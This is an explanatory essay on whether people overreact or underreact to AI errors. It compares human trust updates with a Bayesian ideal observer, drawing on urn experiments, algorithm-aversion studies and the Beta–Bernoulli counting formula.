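# Judging whether people overreact or underreact to AI errors: the ideal-observer benchmark

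## Trust, reliance and the ideal observer

People who watch an AI system make a mistake usually trust it less afterwards. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction study whether this loss of trust is too large, too small or about right. They can do this by comparing people with an ideal observer, an imaginary reasoner that starts from stated assumptions, sees the same evidence as the person and changes its beliefs exactly as much as the rules of probability require. People overreact if their belief or behaviour changes more than the ideal observer's would, and underreact if it changes less.

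Suppose a user thinks an AI system answers correctly 80% of the time, then sees it get a question wrong and lowers the estimate to 70%. To judge whether the user overreacted, one has to know what the 80% was based on and work out how much a single error should change it. If the user had already checked a thousand of the system's answers and found 800 correct, one more error should barely change the estimate, and a ten-point drop is far too large. If the 80% was a guess about a system the user first opened that morning, a ten-point drop could be reasonable, or even too small.

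### Trust, belief and reliance

The word "trust" covers several different measurements. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports three of them for the same 240 people, who worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The first was a trust rating, in which participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they trusted the system. The second was a belief about accuracy, in which they estimated from 0 to 100 the chance that the AI would get the next question right. The third was reliance, measured by whether they answered each question themselves or let the AI answer it.

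*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude toward a machine that affects whether people rely on it, and trust ratings measure that attitude. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on two trust questionnaires, one with twelve items and one with three, changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was. A rating can therefore show that trust fell, but not that it fell too far, because no calculation gives the correct drop on a five-point agreement scale, and two people with the same level of trust may choose different ratings.

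A belief about an AI's accuracy is a probability, and probability theory has rules for how a probability should change. Biswas and colleagues therefore studied this belief, whereas earlier work had studied attitudes. Researchers have to ask people for their beliefs, though. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users typed next but mostly not what they privately believed.

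Reliance is the most important measurement in practice, but it depends on much more than how accurate people believe the AI is. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people handed over more questions when they thought the AI was more accurate, but fewer when they felt sure of their own ability, even with their belief about the AI held constant. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may have to use a system they distrust. Others refuse to use an AI on principle, however accurate it is. Irlenbusch (2026) warns in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that we can infer trust from behaviour only if we also know the incentives and information behind it. The same caution applies to algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err.

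Questionnaires also can't replace observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Yet the correlation was negative within each of three experimental conditions (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, the second too weak to distinguish from zero). The 18% deserves little weight because it is hard to reconcile with these correlations, but neither result supports treating the ratings as a measure of behaviour.

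### Bayes' rule and what the ideal observer needs

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a user believes the AI is either a strong system that gets 90% of questions right or a weak one that gets 60% right. The user thinks "strong" is twice as likely as "weak", so the odds are 2 to 1 and the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The chance that the next answer is correct is the weighted average of the two accuracies: 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 60% = 80%.

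Now the AI makes an error. A strong system errs 10% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. These two figures are the likelihoods, meaning how probable the observed outcome is under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the likelihoods:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 2/1 × 10/40 = 1/2

"Weak" is now twice as likely as "strong", so the chance that the next answer is correct is 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 60% = 70%. On these assumptions, the user who lowered their estimate from 80% to 70% adjusted it by exactly the right amount.

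Under other assumptions, the same fall from 80% to 70% is a mistake. If the odds stay at 2 to 1 but the two possible accuracies are 82% and 76%, the user still starts at 80% but should say 79.6% after the error, so an answer of 70% is a gross overreaction. If the possible accuracies are 95% and 50%, the user again starts at 80%, but the correct answer after the error is 57.5%, so 70% is an underreaction. Asked only "how accurate is this AI?" before the error, all of these users would say 80%. They differ in how far apart they think its possible accuracies are, and the wider the gap, the more a single error should change their estimate. Studies usually allow a range of accuracies and use a formula that counts successes and failures, but the principle is the same.

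*Ideal Observer Theory* (Kersten and Mamassian, 2009) defines an ideal observer as one that achieves the best performance statistically possible on a specified task. Calculating its response requires the likelihoods, the evidence, and a prior, which is how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived (the 2-to-1 odds above). The evidence has to be what the person saw. If a user never finds out that an answer was wrong, an ideal observer that counts the error is using evidence the user didn't have, so it is the wrong benchmark for that user's reaction. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants the correct answer after every question.

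That is enough to form a belief, but choosing an action also requires payoffs, meaning what each choice gains or costs depending on whether the AI is right. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user $10, while checking an answer by hand costs $2.50 and always catches the error. At 80% accuracy, accepting an answer unchecked costs $2 on average, so the user should accept it. At 70% it costs $3, so the user should check. A ten-point fall in belief should therefore switch the user from accepting answers to checking them. But if checking costs $5, the user should keep accepting answers after the same fall, and an onlooker would see no reaction.

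A person who stops using an AI after one error may have changed their belief about its accuracy only slightly, while a person who keeps using it may have changed theirs a lot. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) include payoffs in the definition of a decision task. They separate the belief that the AI is correct from the decision to follow it, because people can go wrong on either. They also measure a mistake by how much it lowers the expected payoff, so when the AI and the person are about equally likely to be right, following the less accurate one is a very small mistake.

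### A wrong level and a wrong reaction

A person's trust in an AI can be wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. The level can be wrong, because the person thinks the AI is better or worse than it is. The reaction can also be wrong, because the person's trust changed too much or too little after they saw some evidence. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, define the level of trust as appropriate when the probability a person assigns to the AI's success equals the true probability. An ideal observer who starts from the person's own prior provides a benchmark for the reaction.

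A user can respond correctly to an error and still misjudge the AI's accuracy, or overreact and end up with the right estimate. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a user gives odds of 4 to 1 that its accuracy is 95% rather than 70%, so they initially expect it to be right 90% of the time. After one error, Bayes' rule lowers that estimate to 80%. A user who says 80% has updated correctly but is still ten points too high. A second user with the same prior drops to 70%. This estimate is correct only by luck, because the drop is twice what one error justified. If the AI's accuracy had been 95%, the same drop would have left the user 25 points too low.

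People start with different beliefs about an AI. Biswas and colleagues found that participants' belief before seeing any answers was about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. Two people who disagree about an AI after watching the same errors may therefore both have reacted correctly. One error isn't enough to make their beliefs converge, but with enough evidence they should, provided that neither person ruled out the truth from the start.

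The field's usual terms, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", don't help us judge how people react to AI errors. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, over-reliance means accepting advice that turns out to be wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Someone who sensibly accepts every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time therefore counts as over-relying on one question in five. The review also finds that most studies score each interaction separately and seldom follow how reliance develops. It is hard to tell from such scores how people react to an error. *Beyond AI Literacy* addresses this more directly by arguing that a high or low trust score can't establish good judgment, which depends partly on whether trust changes with evidence of performance.

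### Where the benchmark comes from

Ideal observers come from the study of perception. According to Kersten and Mamassian, signal detection researchers developed the modern idea in the 1950s. In a typical task, a light is set to high or low, its measured brightness fluctuates, and the observer has to guess the setting. Because the experimenter controls how often each setting occurs and how much the brightness varies, they can calculate the best possible score and compare a person's score with it. People sometimes come very close. In the early 1960s, Horace Barlow showed that human vision in near darkness is so efficient that any explanation of it must work with the retina registering only a few photons.

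Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, made the same kind of comparison for reasoning. In the first experiment in Edwards (1965), *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, people watched points build up on a display like a radar screen and judged which of four hypotheses was true. They drew weaker conclusions than Bayes' rule justified. The task may have been too complicated, so the researchers switched to the simplest one they could devise. They told five undergraduates that each of ten bags held 100 poker chips, mostly red in some bags and mostly blue in the others. The students also knew the exact split, which was 60 to 40 in some rounds and 70 to 30 in others. The experimenter picked a bag and drew 20 chips from it, returning each chip before drawing the next. After every draw, the students revised their probabilities that the bag was mostly red or mostly blue.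 Each student did this 24 times.

The students consistently adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by far too little. One treated chips from a 70–30 bag roughly as if the split were somewhere between 51–49 and 55–45. When the probability under Bayes' rule was above 99.9%, people typically answered between 80% and 90%. Edwards called this conservatism. He suspected that people might simply dislike giving answers near the ends of a probability scale, and a further experiment let some participants answer in odds, which have no upper limit. That reduced the conservatism but didn't remove it. When the evidence carried almost no information, however, people usually adjusted too much.

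Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, confirmed the pattern in three more experiments and found that the shortfall shrank as each chip became less informative. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, reviewed this research and quoted a typical problem from Edwards. One urn is 70% red and the other 70% blue, and twelve chips drawn from one of them are eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that they came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%. The correct answer is 97%, because each red chip in excess of the blue ones multiplies the odds by 7/3, and four of them give odds of about 30 to 1.

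Edwards's group had noticed that their data looked as if people raised the likelihood ratio to some power below the correct value of 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Benjamin estimated that power across experiments. The estimate was 0.20 over 147 problems from 14 papers, and 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. The shortfall grew with the number of observations. After a single observation, the case closest to watching an AI make one error, the average was 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. In the earlier example with the strong and the weak system, a power of 0.70 would take the user from 80% to 73%, while Bayes' rule gives 70%.

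The urn experiments suggest that people will underreact slightly to one AI error and badly to a long record of them. But Edwards told his students what was in the bags and how many there were of each type, so the prior and the likelihoods were known. AI users aren't told what accuracies the system might have. Biswas and colleagues, who also found that people update less than Bayes' rule requires, had to reconstruct each participant's prior by asking what they would believe after one imagined success and one imagined failure.

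## What comparing AI errors with human errors can and cannot show

The urn experiments suggest that people react too weakly to evidence. The best-known claim about algorithms is nearly the opposite, that people abandon an algorithm too readily after seeing it make a mistake. That claim rests on comparisons between an algorithm and a human forecaster. The researchers didn't calculate how far an ideal observer's confidence would have fallen.

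### The 2015 experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They read the application data of real past students and predicted how successful each one had been, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. (The model was a forecasting formula, not an AI system of the kind people now talk to.)

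The researchers split the participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, again with the true answers. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

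Two further studies used a task on which the model had a much bigger advantage. Participants predicted where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their average error was almost twice the model's. The larger of the two had 1,036 participants, who practised on ten states and then chose a forecaster for one paid forecast. *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, two teaching pages that reanalyse the original data, give the number of people in each group who bet on the model:

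| What participants had seen | Admissions study | Larger airline study |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Only their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Only the model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model's forecasts made people much less willing to bet on it, while seeing their own errors made little difference. The effect also appeared when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so attachment to one's own forecasts can't fully explain it. In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied how they paid participants.

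Confidence ratings followed the same pattern. In the admissions study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's performance. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own performance, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that varied what people saw, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human by a statistically reliable amount in only one.

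*Replication report resources*, another teaching page, lists only one published replication of the experiment, in which Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated the larger airline study and found an effect of similar size, about 14 percentage points. The finding that needs explaining is the change after people see the model err, which is narrower than a general preference for humans. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, failed to reproduce a general preference for human advice, and most people in the control groups above bet on the model.

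### From unequal treatment to bias

Getting from these results to a claim of overreaction takes an argument with three premises:

1. The algorithm and the human have the same record.
2. People start with the same belief about both.
3. The record is equally informative about both.

If all of this is true, an ideal observer would lower its confidence in both forecasters by the same amount, and anyone who lowers it more for the algorithm is biased.

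The model made smaller errors than people did in both studies. Among people who saw both forecasters in the admissions study, the model's average error was 23.1 percentiles and their own was 26.7. In the larger airline study, the model's average error was 4.4 ranks and the human error was 8.3. People still lost more confidence in the model. The size of the errors alone can't show whether this was bias, because an error should lower confidence only as far as it is worse than expected.

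The size of the errors affects whether the aversion appears. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) summarises two experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. It appeared when the AI's error was larger than the error people expected from a human, not merely when the AI did worse than they had expected. That is a sensible standard for someone choosing between the two, and it doesn't seem to reflect a blanket intolerance of machine error.

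Starting beliefs also differed. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how often each forecaster would be right, and people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to be right considerably more often than the human. For each forecaster, the next table compares their expectations with those of people who had seen only that forecaster's forecasts. "Right" means within 5 percentiles in the admissions task and exactly right in the airline task. The actual rates for the admissions task are calculated from the average bonuses.

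| Forecaster | Expected, having seen nothing | Expected, having seen this forecaster | Actual | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, admissions | 46.5% | 28.2% | 17.8% | 64% |
| Self, admissions | 37.0% | 27.2% | 13.8% | 42% |
| Model, admissions (versus another person) | 52.9% | 37.5% | 17.9% | 44% |
| Other person, admissions | 45.2% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 27% |
| Model, airline (of 50 states) | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 62% |
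| Self, airline (of 50 states) | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 57% |

On average, participants began far too optimistic about both the humans and the model. Seeing the record brought their expectations closer to the truth, and the average estimate never fell below the actual rate. If people had seen the model get 18% right and then expected it to get 10% right, no amount of openness to evidence could have justified the drop, but their average estimate was 28%. Some individuals may well have lowered their estimates too far, but the group as a whole still overestimated the model.

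The last column adjusts for the different starting points. In the airline study, people closed about the same share of the gap for the model as for themselves, so nearly all of the model's larger fall comes from its higher starting point. In the admissions studies, people still learned more from the model's record than from a human's. Whether that is bias depends on how firmly they had reason to hold each starting belief. Closing 64% of the gap after 15 forecasts is correct if the starting belief deserves as much weight as about nine earlier forecasts, and closing 42% is correct if it deserves the weight of about 20. People have had years to learn how good their own judgment is but had heard of the model only a few minutes earlier, so they can reasonably hold the belief about themselves more firmly. This justification is weaker when the human is a stranger, although even then people know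 more about people than about an unfamiliar formula.

The remaining premise is that a record is equally informative about both forecasters. Participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, giving average scores between 3.67 and 3.91 on a scale where 3 meant that the human and the model were equal and 5 that the human was much better. An ideal observer who believed this would discount a human's early errors when predicting later ones. The belief turned out to be wrong in this task. In the study where everyone saw both forecasters, participants' average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles on the practice forecasts to 28.6 on the ones that counted. But that is a mistake about how people learn, not an overreaction to the model's errors. Some people also argue that machine errors deserve harsher judgment because a machine will repeat them.

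Other evidence looks more like bias. "Algorithm aversion" can also mean judging an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a person. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* reports two studies of such judgments with 1,199 participants. The extra harshness shrank or reversed when the researchers described algorithms as the conventional choice. There is no obvious reason why that description should change what people infer from an error. They may have taken it as a sign that others had found the algorithm reliable, or they may simply have been more forgiving of what is normal.

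Even if every premise held, unequal treatment would prove only that at least one of the two reactions was wrong. Suppose an error should lower confidence by ten points, but people lower it by seven for an AI and by three for a human. They treat the AI more harshly, yet they underreact to both errors. The airline figures fit this possibility. After practice, participants expected to predict 8.4 of the 50 states exactly, nearly four times as many as they actually did, while people who had watched the model expected it to predict about two and a half times as many as it actually did.

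People can also trust human advisers too little. *Management Science*'s *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Kormylo and colleagues (2025) in which investors could take advice from a human expert or an algorithm, with the same financial risk either way. When there was a risk of betrayal, investors rejected the human experts' advice but not the algorithm's, and rejecting the human advice reduced their earnings by 20%. A researcher who treated the reaction to humans as correct would conclude that people trusted the algorithm too much, when the costly mistake was rejecting the human experts' advice.

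### Choosing the worse forecaster

The participants' choices are much stronger evidence against them than the drop in their confidence. In the larger airline study, 255 people saw both forecasters, and 230 of them saw the model do better. Of the 255, 149 bet on themselves. Even if all 25 people who didn't see the model do better were among those 149, at least 124 of the 230 who did still bet on themselves. The same arithmetic gives at least 40 of 61 in the admissions study. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better.

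If accuracy is all that matters, the people who bet on their own forecasts chose badly. Their choice is harder to defend in the airline study, where the model's error was about half the size of theirs and the difference was easy to see within ten forecasts. Betting on themselves cost them about 20 cents on a forecast worth at most a dollar. In the admissions study, the model was within 5 percentiles 18% of the time and participants 14% of the time. That difference comes to about half a correct forecast over 15 students, which a reasonable person could miss.

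But a bad choice between two forecasters shows only that a person ranked them wrongly, which can happen in many ways without overreacting to a mistake. Take the user from the earlier example, whose belief in an AI correctly fell from 80% to 70% after one error. Suppose the AI really is right 70% of the time, and the user is right 60% of the time but believes it is 75%. This user will rely on the AI before the error and drop it afterwards. The user reacted correctly to the error and chose the worse forecaster only because they overestimated their own accuracy, but an onlooker would see someone abandon a better forecaster after a single mistake.

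Something like this happened in the admissions study, where people who had seen only the model's forecasts came to expect 28% of them to be close enough. They had received no bad news about their own forecasts and still expected 33% of those to be close enough. Given these beliefs, it made sense to bet on themselves, so their choices became worse even though their beliefs about the model had become more accurate.

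Overconfidence also matters when people have no new evidence about the algorithm. Among the 206 participants who saw both forecasters, Dietvorst and colleagues gave some an easier target, paying them for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. These people were more confident in their own forecasts than the others were (3.20 against 2.67 out of 5) and less likely to choose the model, though their confidence in the model was about the same. The *Management Science* introduction reports a similar result from a hiring experiment with 754 managers by Dargnies and colleagues (2024). Telling managers how well they had done at hiring raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%.

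Overconfidence can't explain everything, though. People in the admissions study who saw both forecasters expected the model to be close enough 37% of the time and themselves 32% of the time, and 77% of them bet on themselves anyway. In the larger airline study, seeing the model err reduced bets on it from 63% to 55% even among people who thought it would make more perfect predictions than they would. (Participants answered these questions after making their choice, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit it.)

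Another explanation is that people care about more than accuracy. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) treats the choice between an algorithm and a human as a trade-off between the best outcome and control over the decision. Someone who values control may accept a worse forecast to keep it, and an ideal observer with the same values would too. A desire for control can't explain the aversion in the study where participants could bet on a stranger's forecasts, since they had no control either way. But participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, which suggests that control or self-regard adds to the aversion.

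*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) draws the same distinction between doubting an algorithm's ability and disliking having to choose one. In a preregistered experiment, participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and didn't systematically favour the human answers. This is some evidence against a general prejudice about ability, but it doesn't show what happens after people see an error.

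### Identical records under different labels

A cleaner test of unequal treatment gives every source the same record. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people online and analysed 810 after dropping the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. One group learned that the outcomes were stock-market predictions by an AI model, another that they were predictions by a person, and a third that they were dice rolls, which counted as successes if they beat a fixed but unknown threshold. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers paid them 75 pence if one randomly chosen answer was correct.

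Every sequence had a mirror image with the successes and failures swapped. People counted on a success more often after the mostly successful version than after its mirror image, by 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between human forecasters and AI is so small that its statistical significance depends on the test. It was not significant in a rank test on participants' averages but was highly significant in a regression on all 19,440 answers.

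If the gap is real, it goes against the usual account of algorithm aversion, because people were slightly more willing to rely on the AI than on a person with the same mostly unsuccessful record. Participants also didn't avoid AI when they could choose. At the end, the researchers offered everyone one more sequence from either an AI or a human, and about four in five of those who had seen only dice picked the AI.

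People can react less to an AI's record than to a human's without underreacting to the AI's. Inferring underreaction from that difference has the same flaw as the argument for overreaction. Participants knew that different sequences might come from different AI models or different people, so the right response depends on how much the members of each group vary. Suppose human forecasters are right either 70% or 30% of the time and AI models either 60% or 40%, with both possibilities equally likely at first in each case. After six successes in eight, Bayes' rule puts the chance of another success at 69% for a human and 57% for an AI. After two successes in eight, the figures are 31% and 43%. On these assumptions, the ideal observer's estimate moves less than half as far from 50% for the AI as for the human. Anyone who thinks that AI models resemble one another more than people do should react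 less to an AI's record than to a human's.

Yes-or-no answers make the comparison even harder. In this example, the ideal observer would count on a success after the good record and not after the bad one, whichever source the record came from, so its answers would not show the large difference in its beliefs. A participant who is sure that no AI model predicts worse than a coin toss should count on the AI after both records, so a measured reaction of zero would be correct for them.

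Herold and colleagues chose not to assess whether people's inferences were correct, but for the dice there is a natural benchmark. If every threshold from one to six is equally likely and a roll must exceed it to succeed, the chance of another success is 70% after six successes in eight rolls and 30% after two. An ideal observer would therefore always count on a success after the first record and never after the second, a difference of 100 percentage points. The difference among participants was only 30 points, so they underreacted. The experiment allows a confident verdict only for the dice, because participants knew that a fixed threshold produced each sequence. Part of the reason for the underreaction seems to be the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck must even out. When the successes in a dice sequence came late instead of early, people were 14 points less likely to count on another,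 whereas the timing hardly mattered for AI and human forecasters.

### One-off and repeated choices

In both the 2015 experiments and the experiment with identical records, participants judged forecasters they had only just encountered. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examined patients with much more at stake, who made 221,000 decisions about insulin doses and could use an algorithm for them. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm after it made a mistake by less than they increased it after making a mistake themselves. The 2015 account predicts that the reduction would be larger than the increase.

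Lin then ran a laboratory experiment that produced both patterns. The asymmetry favoured humans when people made a single choice, as in 2015, but favoured the algorithm when they chose repeatedly. So the patients' illness, experience or unusual fondness for technology doesn't fully explain the difference.

An ideal observer could also behave differently in the two settings. A person who has used an algorithm for months has a long record to weigh against its latest mistake, and can reverse their decision at the next dose. Participants in the admissions study had seen at most 15 forecasts and had to commit to one forecaster for the next ten. Repetition may also correct people's views of their own ability. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, which had people forecast a share price 40 times, was based on the hypothesis that clear feedback and payment would reduce overconfidence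 and therefore algorithm aversion.

These explanations don't rule out bias in either setting. Patients may have stuck with the algorithm out of habit, for example, or their own mistakes may have been larger and more alarming than the algorithm's. But a stronger reaction to one source's mistakes doesn't by itself prove overreaction. If it did, the single choices would show that people overreact to algorithms' mistakes, and the insulin decisions would show that they overreact to their own.

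## The benchmark that counts successes and failures

The usual way to calculate how much a person's belief about an AI should change is to count the AI's right and wrong answers and add them to an imaginary record that represents what the person believed beforehand. Statisticians call this the Beta–Bernoulli model.

### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose a user has never tried an AI system but expects it to be right 80% of the time. The model treats that expectation as if it came from past answers, 80% of them correct. The number of imagined answers is the prior strength, written n0. If n0 is 10, the user starts with an imaginary record of eight right and two wrong. When real answers arrive, the ideal observer adds them to the record and works out the new share of correct answers:

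belief = (n0 × m + c) / (n0 + c + f)

Here m is the starting belief, c is the number of correct answers seen and f is the number of wrong ones. If the AI gets three answers right and two wrong, this user's belief should become (8 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 73%.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak system, the user considered only two accuracies, 90% and 60%. The Beta–Bernoulli model allows every accuracy between 0 and 100% and gives each one a weight. An AI with accuracy θ produces a particular sequence of c correct and f wrong answers with probability θ^c × (1−θ)^f, which is the likelihood. The starting weights come from a family of curves called beta distributions, which have the same form:

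starting weight of θ ∝ θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1)

Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the likelihood, so the exponents add up:

new weight of θ ∝ θ^(a+c−1) × (1−θ)^(b+f−1)

This is another beta distribution, with a raised by the number of correct answers and b by the number of wrong ones. The average accuracy under a beta distribution is a/(a+b), which is also the chance that the next answer will be correct. So the starting a and b act as counts of imagined right and wrong answers, n0 is their sum, and adding the real counts gives the formula above. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use this formula as the benchmark when they reanalyze their experiment in *The Belief Update Gate*.

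The formula assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes, so old answers count as much as new ones and their order makes no difference. A user who starts at 80% and sees eight correct answers followed by two errors should end at 80%, and so should one who sees the two errors first. The assumption is doubtful for a product that its developer keeps updating.

The benchmark also assumes that outcomes are independent once the AI's accuracy is known. If an AI misreads a document and then gets five questions about it wrong, the user may learn little more from the five errors than from one, but the benchmark counts all five as separate evidence. It also gives every error the same weight, whether the AI got an obscure date wrong or failed to add two and two.

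Finally, the person has to see every outcome, or at least a fair sample. Someone who checks only suspicious-looking answers will find a higher share of errors than the AI makes overall. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a version of the model to predict people's trust in drones. They list several of these assumptions as limitations: that ability is constant, that outcomes are simply right or wrong, and that people learn the results immediately.

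### One fall, three verdicts

The formula lowers the belief by m/(n0 + 1) after a single error and raises it by (1 − m)/(n0 + 1) after a single success. The table applies the formula to three users who all start at 80%, see one error and drop to 70%.

| Prior strength | Correct belief after one error | Correct belief after one success | Actual fall compared with the correct fall | Verdict on the fall to 70% |
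|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 84% | 0.63 times | Underreaction |
| 7 | 70% | 82.5% | Equal | Exactly right |
| 19 | 76% | 81% | 2.5 times | Overreaction |

The calculation also works backwards. A fall of size d after one error is correct if n0 equals m/d − 1. A fall from 80% to 79% is correct for a prior strength of 79, and a fall from 80% to 20% is correct for a prior strength of one third. Since n0 can be any positive number, any fall that leaves the belief above zero is correct for some n0, so no single fall can be called an overreaction unless something limits n0. The person's history sometimes limits it. The user who had already checked a thousand answers should have a prior strength of about a thousand, so their belief should fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

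The choice of a beta distribution matters little, at least for the first error, because the correct fall for any starting weights is their variance (the average squared distance from their mean, m) divided by 1 − m. The user who gave odds of 2 to 1 that the AI's accuracy was 90% rather than 60% had a mean of 80% and a variance of 0.02. A beta distribution with a mean of 80% and a prior strength of 7 has the same variance, so in both cases the estimated accuracy should fall by ten points.

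After a second error in a row, the two estimates differ slightly, at 63% for the user with two possibilities and 62% for the beta distribution. After ten errors in a row, they are 60% and 33%, because a user who considers only 90% and 60% can never go below 60%. For long runs of errors, a verdict can therefore depend on which accuracies the researcher assumes the person thought possible.

### Why errors should move high beliefs more

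In every row of the table, an error moves the belief four times as far as a success. This is because an ideal observer can't expect its own belief to rise or fall. If a user at 80% expected to be at 85% after the next answer, they would already have reason to say 85%. A user at 80% expects a success with probability 0.8 and an error with probability 0.2, so the possible rise and fall have to balance:

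0.8 × rise = 0.2 × fall, so fall = 4 × rise

With a prior strength of 7, for example, the rise is 2.5 points and the fall is 10. In general, an error should move the belief m/(1 − m) times as far as a success. This ratio is 1 at a belief of 50%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Below 50%, a success should move the belief further than an error, so someone who expects an AI to be right only 20% of the time should react four times as strongly to a success as to an error. The ratio does not depend on the prior strength or on the shape of the starting weights.

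A sequence whose expected change is always zero is called a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this property to test whether people update rationally when nobody knows what the right beliefs are. For instance, an ideal observer who gives an event a 5% chance can become certain of it only 5% of the time. (The philosopher Kevin Dorst rejects the underlying principle and argues that people can rationally predict which way their beliefs will move, according to a critical reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*. But the principle holds for standard Bayesian updating, which is what the ideal observer does by definition.)

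The martingale property also limits how much a belief can be expected to move in total, even if n0 is unknown. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected sum of squared changes in an estimate equals the expected reduction in its variance. For a belief about a fixed accuracy that starts at 80%, the variance can't exceed 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so neither can the expected sum. A single 40-point swing adds 0.16 to the sum, but an unlucky sequence of answers could cause it. Twenty such swings add up to 3.2, which has at most a 5% chance of happening under the user's own starting beliefs. Repeated large swings can therefore count against a user whose prior strength is unknown, although a single fall can't.

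As the four-to-one ratio shows, an ideal observer who thinks well of a system loses more confidence after a failure than it gains after a success. Studies of automation have repeatedly found that errors also reduce people's trust more than successes increase it. Some researchers call this a negativity bias, but the asymmetry shows bias only if it differs from m/(1 − m).

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, provide numbers to compare with that ratio. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale later converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

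When participants' own first and final answers were both wrong, their trust fell by 4.2 points if the aid had also been wrong and rose by 1.6 if it had been right. When both of their answers were right, trust fell by 3.7 points if the aid had been wrong and rose by 1.2 if it had been right. Errors therefore changed trust 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as successes, respectively. These ratios are correct for people who believe the aid is right 72% and 76% of the time. Those beliefs are reasonable, because the aids were right 70% to 90% of the time.

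The agreement may be partly luck. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, and these averages combine all three groups. An ideal observer should also show a larger asymmetry with a more accurate aid, but Yang and colleagues found that the aid's accuracy had no significant effect on how much trust changed. Still, the asymmetry alone is no reason to think these participants overreacted to errors.

Another result from the experiment is better evidence of bias. When participants' first answer was right and the aid's recommendation was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended up with the right one. The aid had made an error in both cases, so the counting formula requires the same fall. (Someone who treats trust as more than a belief about accuracy might defend the difference, since only one of the errors did any harm.)

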